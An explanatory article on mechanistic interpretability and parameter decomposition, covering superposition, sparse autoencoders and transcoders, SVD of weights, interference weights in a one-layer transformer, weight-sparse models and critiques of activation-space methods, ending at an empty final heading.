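# Decomposing neural network weights into circuits

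## Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output by long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. A training procedure adjusts them little by little, over a huge number of examples, until the outputs are good. The largest language models have trillions of weights, and reading through them doesn't reveal what any one of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how trained networks do what they do. Most of its research has dealt with activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a particular input. Parameter decomposition, a branch that developed in 2025 and 2026, instead splits the weights into simpler pieces, each with one job, so that people can study each piece separately.

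### Layers

Neural networks compute in layers. Each layer multiplies a vector (a list of numbers) by a weight matrix (a rectangular table of weights), then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each output number is the activation of one neuron, and the corresponding row of the matrix holds that neuron's weights.

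Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, the first with weights (1, −1) and the second with weights (2, 1). Each neuron computes the dot product of its weights and the input, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. On the input (2, 3), the first neuron computes 1×2 − 1×3 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second computes 2×2 + 1×3 = 7, so the activations are (0, 7). On the input (4, 1), the same weights give activations of (3, 9). Without the ReLU nonlinearity, there would be little point in stacking layers, because two consecutive weight matrices could be multiplied into one.

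Replacing both of the first neuron's weights with zeros leaves the layer's output at (0, 7) on the input (2, 3), but changes the output on (4, 1). This test is called an ablation. It removes part of a network, wholly or partly, to check whether the output changes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) assume that a typical network does not use all of its parts on every input, and argue that without this kind of modularity, a network could not be decomposed into separate working units.

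### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. An embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector. The model then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input, then adds its output back to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Interpretability researchers call these multiplications "reading from" the stream and these additions "writing to" it.

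Two kinds of layer alternate. One of them, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token position separately. Its up matrix maps the stream to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A nonlinearity follows, and the down matrix then maps the neurons' activations back to the size of the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a pair of vectors. The vector from the up matrix detects a pattern, and the vector from the down matrix is scaled by the neuron's activation and added to the stream. Many recent models have a third matrix, the gate, whose output multiplies that of the up matrix, but the description of a neuron as an input pattern and an output vector still roughly holds.

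Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads that run side by side, and each head has four matrices:

- The query matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the stream at that position and every earlier one into keys. The dot product of the query with a key is the score for that key's position, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
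- The value matrix extracts a vector from each of those positions. The head adds these vectors up in proportion to the shares, and the output matrix maps the total back into the stream.

The query and key matrices determine where information comes from, the value and output matrices determine what information arrives, and researchers can study the two separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

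The small model that Braun and colleagues decomposed has four pairs of attention and MLP layers and a stream of 768 dimensions. Each attention layer has six heads of 128 dimensions, and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. With the heads' matrices stacked together, each pair has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices. The model's 24 matrices contain about 28 million weights, and the embeddings bring the total to 67 million.

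Training a language model means lowering its cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a text. For example, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/15 has a loss of about 2.7. To compare an altered network with the original, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

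### Matrices as sums of simpler matrices

A rank-one matrix reads one direction of its input and writes its output along one direction. For example, multiplying every entry of the column (1, 2) by every entry of the row (1, −1) gives a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). This matrix takes the dot product of its input with (1, −1) and multiplies (1, 2) by the result. For the input (4, 1), the dot product is 3, so the output is (3, 6). The input (2, 2) is perpendicular to (1, −1), so the output is (0, 0).

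Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed. The layer in the example above had rows (1, −1) and (2, 1). Subtracting the rank-one matrix just described leaves a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). This matrix also has rank one, and it reads the second input and writes to the second neuron. On the input (4, 1), the two pieces contribute (3, 6) and (0, 3), which add up to the (3, 9) that the whole matrix gave before ReLU.

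A more obvious way to split the same matrix is one neuron at a time, into a piece with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) and a piece with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). There are infinitely many other splits, since any two reading directions that are not on the same line will work. No split is arithmetically better than another, so anyone who hopes the pieces will correspond to steps in the network's algorithm needs a further criterion. Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into vectors called parameter components, and it is largely an attempt to supply such a criterion for them.

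### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

The terms "feature" and "circuit" come from work on vision networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If a layer has two neurons, that space is a plane, each input corresponds to a point on it, and a direction is a fixed mixture of the two neurons. A single neuron is a direction along one axis. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. When Olah and colleagues understood the neurons at both ends of a connection, they could often make sense of the weights between them too. For instance, the weights from a simple curve detector to a more complex one were strongly positive along the shape of the curve.

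Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three have in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

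The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in a small network trained to compress five numbers, the features, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present and differed in importance, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, it kept all five, representing them as arrows from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners.

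Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. To recover the features, the network takes the dot product of the stored point with each arrow. If the arrows have length 1 and only the first feature is present, at strength 1, this gives 1 for the first feature, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 for each of the two on the far side. The last four values are interference, since those features are absent. ReLU sets the negative values to zero. A slight negative bias, a fixed number added before ReLU, reduces the 0.31s, and the network uses longer arrows to make up for the amount the bias subtracts from the true feature.

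Superposition fails when features coincide. If the first and third features are both present at full strength, their dot products are 0.19 each, while the absent second feature, which lies between them, gets 0.62. Superposition is still useful when features are rare. If five independent features are each present 5% of the time, two or more coincide on only about 2% of inputs, so the occasional large error does less harm than leaving out three features altogether.

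Superposition also makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable. Five arrows cannot all lie along two axes, so if the two dimensions were neurons, each neuron would respond to several features. A network can share neurons between circuits in a similar way. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine one on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the lowest achievable loss is about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

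### Dictionaries for activations

If features are directions that outnumber the neurons, one can try to recover them from the activations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty pushes most features to zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP of 512 neurons, and studied most closely a dictionary of 4,096 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) likewise reported features that an automated score rated as easier to interpret, on average,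 than neurons.

An autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, so it describes a state of the network but not how the network computes the next one. A transcoder models that step by learning to imitate an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It has far more units than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, judged 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which was which. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable, so the transcoder features were at least as interpretable in this sample. Transcoders have since grown larger, and those that *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) applies to the Qwen-3 language models have 163,840 features each. Features in cross-layer transcoders contribute to the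 outputs of several later MLPs as well as the nearest one.

Two papers from 2026 make the case against neurons look weaker. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly when every other neuron was held at its average activation (mean ablation) rather than set to 0 (zero ablation). Circuits built from autoencoder features were no smaller. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. At its strongest activations, a neuron was about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature, and unrelated meanings appeared only over its wider range of activations. But transcoders were clearly better on narrow concepts: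 for 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on its phrase about three times in four, and the best neuron almost never did. Neurons are evidently better units than researchers had supposed, but they do not capture every concept well.

These dictionaries all either describe activations or use a substitute network to imitate the step between them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the parameters, which are what a network learns and which implement an algorithm that transforms activations step by step. Activations are the inputs and outputs of each step, a point that Goodfire, the company where much of the work on parameter decomposition takes place, also stresses in its *Paper Summary*. The weights carry out the steps. They are stored in a few dozen or a few hundred large matrices, and the existing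 divisions into neurons, heads and layers do not reliably match separate jobs. There are also infinitely many ways to split these matrices into simpler ones. The question is whether any of these ways matches the steps of the network's own algorithm, so that people can understand the weights one part at a time.

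## Reading circuits straight from the weights

The simplest way to study weights is to read them directly, which worked surprisingly well in vision networks. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced how curve detectors combine into a circle detector, eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog's head, and wheels and windows into a car. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), from the same project, compares a network's weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program. The most thorough reading is in *Curve Circuits* (2021), where researchers worked out from the weights how the network detects curves. They then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and its neurons responded to curves of many sizes and angles much as the trained ones did.

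This kind of reading depends on neurons with clear meanings. When neurons are polysemantic, one option is to decompose each weight matrix along directions other than those of its neurons.

### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one pieces. The pieces' reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are their writing directions. Each piece has a strength, called its singular value. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, 1) from the previous section splits into two pieces. One has strength 2.30, reads along (0.96, 0.29) and writes along (0.29, 0.96). The other has strength 1.30, reads along (−0.29, 0.96) and writes along (−0.96, 0.29). There are infinitely many ways to split this matrix into two rank-one pieces, but only this one makes both sets of directions perpendicular.

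When a piece writes to the residual stream, researchers can multiply its writing direction by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens whose scores rise most. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) reports that earlier work found these tokens often form recognisable groups. The method takes little compute because it needs no training. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) used it to look for separate functions inside single attention heads and MLPs. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) offers it as an alternative to sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

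However, SVD never returns more pieces than the matrix's rank, because the pieces' output directions must be perpendicular and the outputs of a rank-r matrix span only r dimensions. A matrix that writes to a stream of 768 dimensions therefore yields at most 768 pieces, even if the network uses it for thousands of jobs. For example, the network that stored five features as a pentagon in two dimensions has a storage matrix with two rows and five columns, so SVD returns only two pieces for the five features. Since the pentagon is regular, the two strengths are equal, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane would do as well as any others.

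Manvi and Tajreen get past the limit by dividing the matrices of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, into blocks of adjacent columns and applying SVD to each block. They score a writing direction by the share of the layer's output that lies along it, minus the share along a random direction. For the MLP down matrix in layer 12, their directions average 0.122, against 0.015 for SVD of the whole matrix. This comparison favours directions that overlap. The shares of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so 36 of them could not average more than 1/36, or 0.028. The method also uses 36 directions, two from each of 18 blocks, but directions from different blocks need not be perpendicular, so the same part of the output can count several times. The blocks are also arbitrary, since reordering a layer's neurons changes which columns are adjacent but not what the network computes.

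SVD also handles only one matrix at a time, while an MLP has a nonlinearity between its up and down matrices. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) studies a type of layer that avoids this problem. Each neuron in a bilinear MLP takes the dot products of the input with two weight vectors and multiplies the results. A three-dimensional table describes the whole layer, with one entry for each combination of two inputs and one output. For any one output, the table reduces to a symmetric matrix, which eigendecomposition, a close relative of SVD, splits into perpendicular directions. The output is a weighted sum of the squares of the input's components along those directions. For example, a neuron that multiplies x₁ by x₂ computes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

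Pearce and colleagues found interpretable low-rank structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, meaning that a few directions accounted for most of the computation. Bilinear layers also performed competitively with ordinary ones. But the method only works on networks trained with such layers, and the number of directions for each output still cannot exceed the number of inputs.

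### Virtual weights and interference

A circuit usually runs through several layers. In a transformer, each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so one can multiply the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of the product virtual weights. They connect the two layers directly, no matter how many layers lie between. If a neuron writes (1, 2) to the stream and a later neuron reads along (3, −1), the virtual weight between them is the dot product, 1×3 − 2×1 = 1. Each unit of activation in the first neuron then adds 1 to the input of the second, ignoring the rescaling that most transformers apply before each layer.

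The shortest path through a transformer skips all the layers. Multiplying the embedding by the unembedding gives a table with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. This path carries no information about earlier tokens, so it can represent only which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

Virtual weights can connect features as well as neurons, and a table of virtual weights between well-chosen features would look like the wiring diagram that circuit researchers want. But all these connections share the same narrow stream. In the pentagon network, the virtual weights between features are the dot products between the arrows, so ten actual weights produce 25 virtual ones. Five of them copy the features to their own outputs, which is the network's task, and the other 20 exist only because five arrows cannot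 all be perpendicular in a plane.

Such connections are called interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, discusses two ways to define them. One is to compare the virtual weights with those that an uncompressed network would have learned. The other is to ablate each virtual weight and count it as interference if the loss doesn't rise.

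Olah, Turner and Conerly first compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. They then gave a second network a harder task, with 128 features, 16 dimensions and a random pattern of connections to learn. Here the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them.

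Testing every weight is not practical in a large model. Ten million features at each end of a connection make 100 trillion virtual weights, and Anthropic already trains cross-layer transcoders with tens of millions of features. Olah, Turner and Conerly say this problem is the main reason Anthropic turned to attribution graphs, which trace one prompt at a time. They also leave open whether safety research can ignore interference weights. Some researchers suspect that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

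### A one-layer transformer written out in full

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then looked for interference weights in a trained language model. Their transformer has 2.9 million weights and a single layer, with a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. They left out normalisation and biases so that every path through the model would be a fixed product of matrices. To avoid polysemantic neurons, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They added the transcoder's errors back as a separate correction, which kept the model's output exactly the same.

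They then multiplied out every path. The model has 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. Each input can affect the output directly or through any of the four heads, and each head also has a weight for every pair of inputs that helps determine where it attends.

| From | To | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Score of next token | 21.0 |
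| Token or position | Transcoder feature | 21.0 |
| Transcoder feature | Score of next token | 16.8 |
| Token or position, through a head | Score of next token | 83.9 |
| Token or position, through a head | Transcoder feature | 83.9 |
| Token or position | Attention to another token or position | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the size of the original model. The expansion gives each connection its own number but adds no information, because the roughly 5 million weights of the model and the transcoder determine all the entries.

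For example, the training text includes titles in capital letters, and the model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to the next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. The other paths also favor other tokens, with attention raising the score of "ely" the most and the MLP raising the score of "ATION" the most. The model still predicts "E" because it is the only token that scores fairly well on every path.

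Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each virtual weight. The first, effectiveness, is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here p contains the model's probabilities for each possible next token, and a contains the amounts the weight adds to each token's score. Varₚ(a) is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability, and E is the average over a large body of text. F is the Fisher information matrix. A weight that adds the same amount to every score has an effectiveness of zero, as it should, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

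For a weight w that affects the score of a single token j, the formula becomes ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)], where s is the activation of the weight's source. Suppose w is 2 and its source is a token that appears once in every thousand tokens of text. If the model gives j a probability of 0.2 whenever the source is present, the effectiveness is ½ × 4 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.00032. If the model gives j a probability of only 0.0001, the same weight is 1,600 times less effective. Roughly the same thing happens with "utions". Other paths lower its score so much that the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

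The second property, helpfulness, is the average change in loss from removing the weight. If the loss rises, the weight was helping. When a weight adds sw to the score of token j, removing it changes the loss by log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if j is the correct next token. For a positive weight, the first term is always negative, because raising one token's score takes probability away from all the others. The weight can therefore lower the loss only when j is correct, and "utions" is never correct after "IN".

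Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. But for one transcoder feature, which responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights are all helpful without reranking. They lead to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights lead to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down the list but still leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

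A third feature fires on line breaks in computer code. Attention detects that the surrounding text is code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop the feature from firing on spaces there. The feature's largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but these have little net effect because positions reach the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Looking only at the largest inputs would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position.

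Turner and colleagues also sampled 1,111 weights from all six families. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle included both helpful and harmful ones, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

They then removed the least effective weights from the whole model. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by 0.01 nats (the unit for loss based on natural logarithms), which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by a little under 0.1 nats. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage. When only 1% of the weights remained, about as many as the original model had, predictions deteriorated badly.

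Most virtual weights are dispensable, but the number left is still huge. In a sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. Tens of percent still did when only effects statistically distinguishable from zero were counted, which means tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model. A less strict standard, keeping just enough weights to preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, would take an estimated 2.43% of them. That is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of weights in the original model. Preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of single weights, and removing many at once could have a different effect.

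In this model, a weight's size did not reliably indicate what the weight does, and the better indicators required text as well as weights. For example, the matrices alone don't show that "utions" never follows "IN". Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the original number of parameters is crude, since a long table can have a short description. They suspect that the problem is the choice of units, not the filter. If 500 adjectives can each precede 1,000 nouns, a table of single tokens needs 500,000 weights, but with one unit for adjectives and one for nouns, about 1,500 are enough. Better units would not eliminate interference, though. Turner and colleagues also expect it between the parameter components of later methods, because those components interact through the stream too.

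### Training with most weights at zero

Another remedy is to train a network with few connections. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. The models started out dense, with nearly all their weights nonzero, and the number allowed to be nonzero then fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The researchers also limited activations, keeping about one in four.

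Training such a network favours keeping concepts separate, because a neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the stream. Spreading a concept over many dimensions uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere. Gao and colleagues also gave the models a dense table of which token tends to follow which, like the one the direct path from embedding to unembedding provides, so the sparse weights did not have to memorise common token pairs.

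To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task, described as a set of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head (one dimension of its queries, keys or values), or a single dimension of the stream where a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

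The search gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. An on/off switch has no slope for training to follow, so Gao and colleagues substituted the slope of a smooth curve. They froze every switched-off node at its average activation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

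The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works in two steps:

- In the first MLP, one neuron becomes positive on any opening quotation mark. A second becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
- In a later attention layer, one head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

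The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think this suggests that researchers might one day trace such a circuit without a task to guide them. They are less hopeful about more complicated circuits. The six main channels in a circuit that determines whether to close a nested list have 283 edges, and the parts they left out of their description have another 1,217.

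The researchers used the nested-list circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the average and make the model fail to detect that the list is nested. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a plausible diagram, because the researchers predicted the mistake from the circuit before they saw it.

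On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. Removing only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on the task. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Wider models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

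For that reason, they also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond, using small translators called bridges to convert activations between the models before every attention layer and MLP. Training rewarded hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

In one test, the sparse model had a channel for the type of quotation mark. The researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark, then used the bridge to apply the change that would make the sparse channel indicate a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These experiments show that a direction in the dense model carries the same information as a channel in the sparse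 one, but not that the dense model's weights compute it in the same way. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### Follow-up work on sparse models

Small circuits are useful only if they match what the complete model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiments with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the advantage was slight on the third. Drori then used the pruning method to find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" if it contains a man's name and "when" if it contains a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

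Other pruned circuits did real tasks differently from the complete model. In one model, an attention head attended to the name in the sentence to choose a pronoun. The pruned circuit had lost the queries and keys that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still gave the right answer because the remaining value channels responded almost only to names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive on men's names in the complete model and negative on women's names in the pruned circuit.

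The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned the model using sentences in which the two people were of opposite sex. A circuit can solve these correctly by matching the pronoun to the first person's sex. It can also choose the opposite of the second person's sex, but this method fails when both people are of the same sex. The full model got 81% of the same-sex sentences right, so it cannot have been relying on the second method. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found a circuit that uses the second method.

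One of the developers of parameter decomposition replied to Drori that someone who can freely choose which nodes to delete from a large network can pick deletions whose errors cancel out, and so get almost any result with very few nodes left. The developer recommended deleting random or deliberately awkward combinations instead. Drori's settings may also be part of the problem. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, and concedes that the averages used by Gao and colleagues might have been more faithful. With averages, however, the pronoun circuit grew to around 100 nodes. Drori's criticism concerns the pruning method and doesn't settle whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

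Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning altogether and tested single weights. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program that identifies such places. One program, for example, might look for particular numbers, and another for a letter sequence after a quotation mark. To pass, a program had to satisfy three conditions:

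- Restoring the weight only where the program applies undoes at least 75% of the effect on the loss.
- Restoring it only everywhere else undoes at most 25%.
- The program applies to no more than half of all positions.

A weight then had to pass the test reliably on ten new pieces of text. In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model from Drori. In Drori's dense model of the same design, 1.5% passed, and in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, 0.4% did. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with the largest effect on the loss passed.

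A program that passes the test describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models, though these still did much better than dense models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that single weights are poor units for dense networks, and hope to apply their test to better units once a method such as parameter decomposition provides them.

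## Whether features found in activations are the ones the network uses

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders already offer features as an alternative to neurons and single weights, and people can interpret many of them. But the network may not use a feature that people can interpret. In early 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a general argument for this concern in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. The argument applies to methods that decompose the activations of one layer at a time, without information about what the rest of the network does with them.

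The post distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations give the shortest description of the numbers that pass through a layer. Features of the model give the simplest diagram of the network's whole computation, with few connections and with separate modules for separate jobs. The argument has three premises:

- Activations contain structure that the network does not use.
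- Some of the structure that the network does use is not apparent in the activations of any single layer.
- A method that works only from one layer's activations cannot tell used structure from unused structure.

If all three hold, a dictionary learned from activations will not match the features the network uses, and circuits drawn between the dictionary's entries may look tangled even when the underlying algorithm is simple.

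### Structure in the data

Suppose a small network takes two numbers, x and y, and computes x + 2y, and in all the data the point (x, y) happens to lie on a complicated curve. An autoencoder trained on the network's activations would divide the curve into short segments and assign each a latent, which is an entry in a learned dictionary that may or may not be a feature of the network. These latents would describe the data well, but the network's computation doesn't depend on the curve. Text contains far more regularities than a language model of finite size can learn to use, so the model's activations should still contain many that it doesn't use.

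In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find readable latents even in networks that have learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled latent, then used it to judge which marked tokens really activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, which removed the structure of the text.

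The latents in randomised models, however, tended to fire on only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The gap in scores was also wider for small models, and a commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum discussion of the result, attributed part of it to the scoring procedure. Arguably, the latents correctly describe what a random network does, which is mostly to pass its input along in scrambled form. Even so, a high readability score is not evidence that the network learned the feature.

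### Dictionaries that divide things differently

A network may use the structure in its activations but divide it up differently than an autoencoder does. The Apollo researchers imagine a curve in a ten-dimensional space, which an autoencoder covers with 500 latents, one per tiny segment. The network might use only 100 directions, spread thinly over most of the curve and packed closely on the few stretches that later layers depend on. The activations do not indicate which stretches those are. Curves like this occur in real networks. For example, in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, an autoencoder on the input to the first layer finds a set of latents that trace out the positions in the text.

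Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Because the network was the same each time, these dictionaries cannot all be complete lists of its features, though each might contain a different part of a longer list.

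An autoencoder can also learn combinations of the model's features instead of the features themselves. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. The model's features are then blue, red, square and circle, and every object activates two of them. If the autoencoder learns one latent per combination, every object activates only one. This also lowers the total strength of the active latents. If the red and square directions are perpendicular and have length 1, their sum has length √2, so one latent of strength about 1.41 replaces two with a total strength of 2. Both dictionaries have four entries and reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the combinations.

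The same four kinds of activation could also occur in a network whose later layers do respond to particular combinations. An autoencoder trained on this layer would receive the same data from both networks and learn the same dictionary, which would be wrong for one of them. The Apollo researchers do not claim that autoencoders always find combinations. In some larger spaces the separate features would be sparser, but that would not prove the network uses them either.

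### Directions that nothing reads

The post's last example concerns functions that take several neurons to compute. A layer approximates x² with ten neurons, and the next matrix adds up their activations with fixed weights. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output, and the nine directions perpendicular to it are by-products. Training an autoencoder on the activations does nothing to favor the direction that affects the output.

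The features found in activations can differ from the ones the network uses. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The activations are (3, 0) when x is 3 and (0, 3) when x is −3. Since only one neuron is active at a time, an autoencoder will learn one latent for each. But the network's output depends only on the sum of the two activations, which neither latent represents. The difference between the activations is x, so they also contain its sign, which doesn't affect the output.

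Here the next matrix uses only one direction, so one can find the right direction by looking at that matrix. Superposition makes this much harder. The post describes an MLP with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons, so the average neuron takes part in 20 functions. The MLP writes the results to a stream of 10,000 dimensions. Each function occupies its own ten-dimensional subspace, the subspaces overlap, and perhaps one direction in each affects later layers. An autoencoder might find many directions that lie near these subspaces, and so seem related to a recognisable task, without finding the ones the network uses.

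### Replies to the argument

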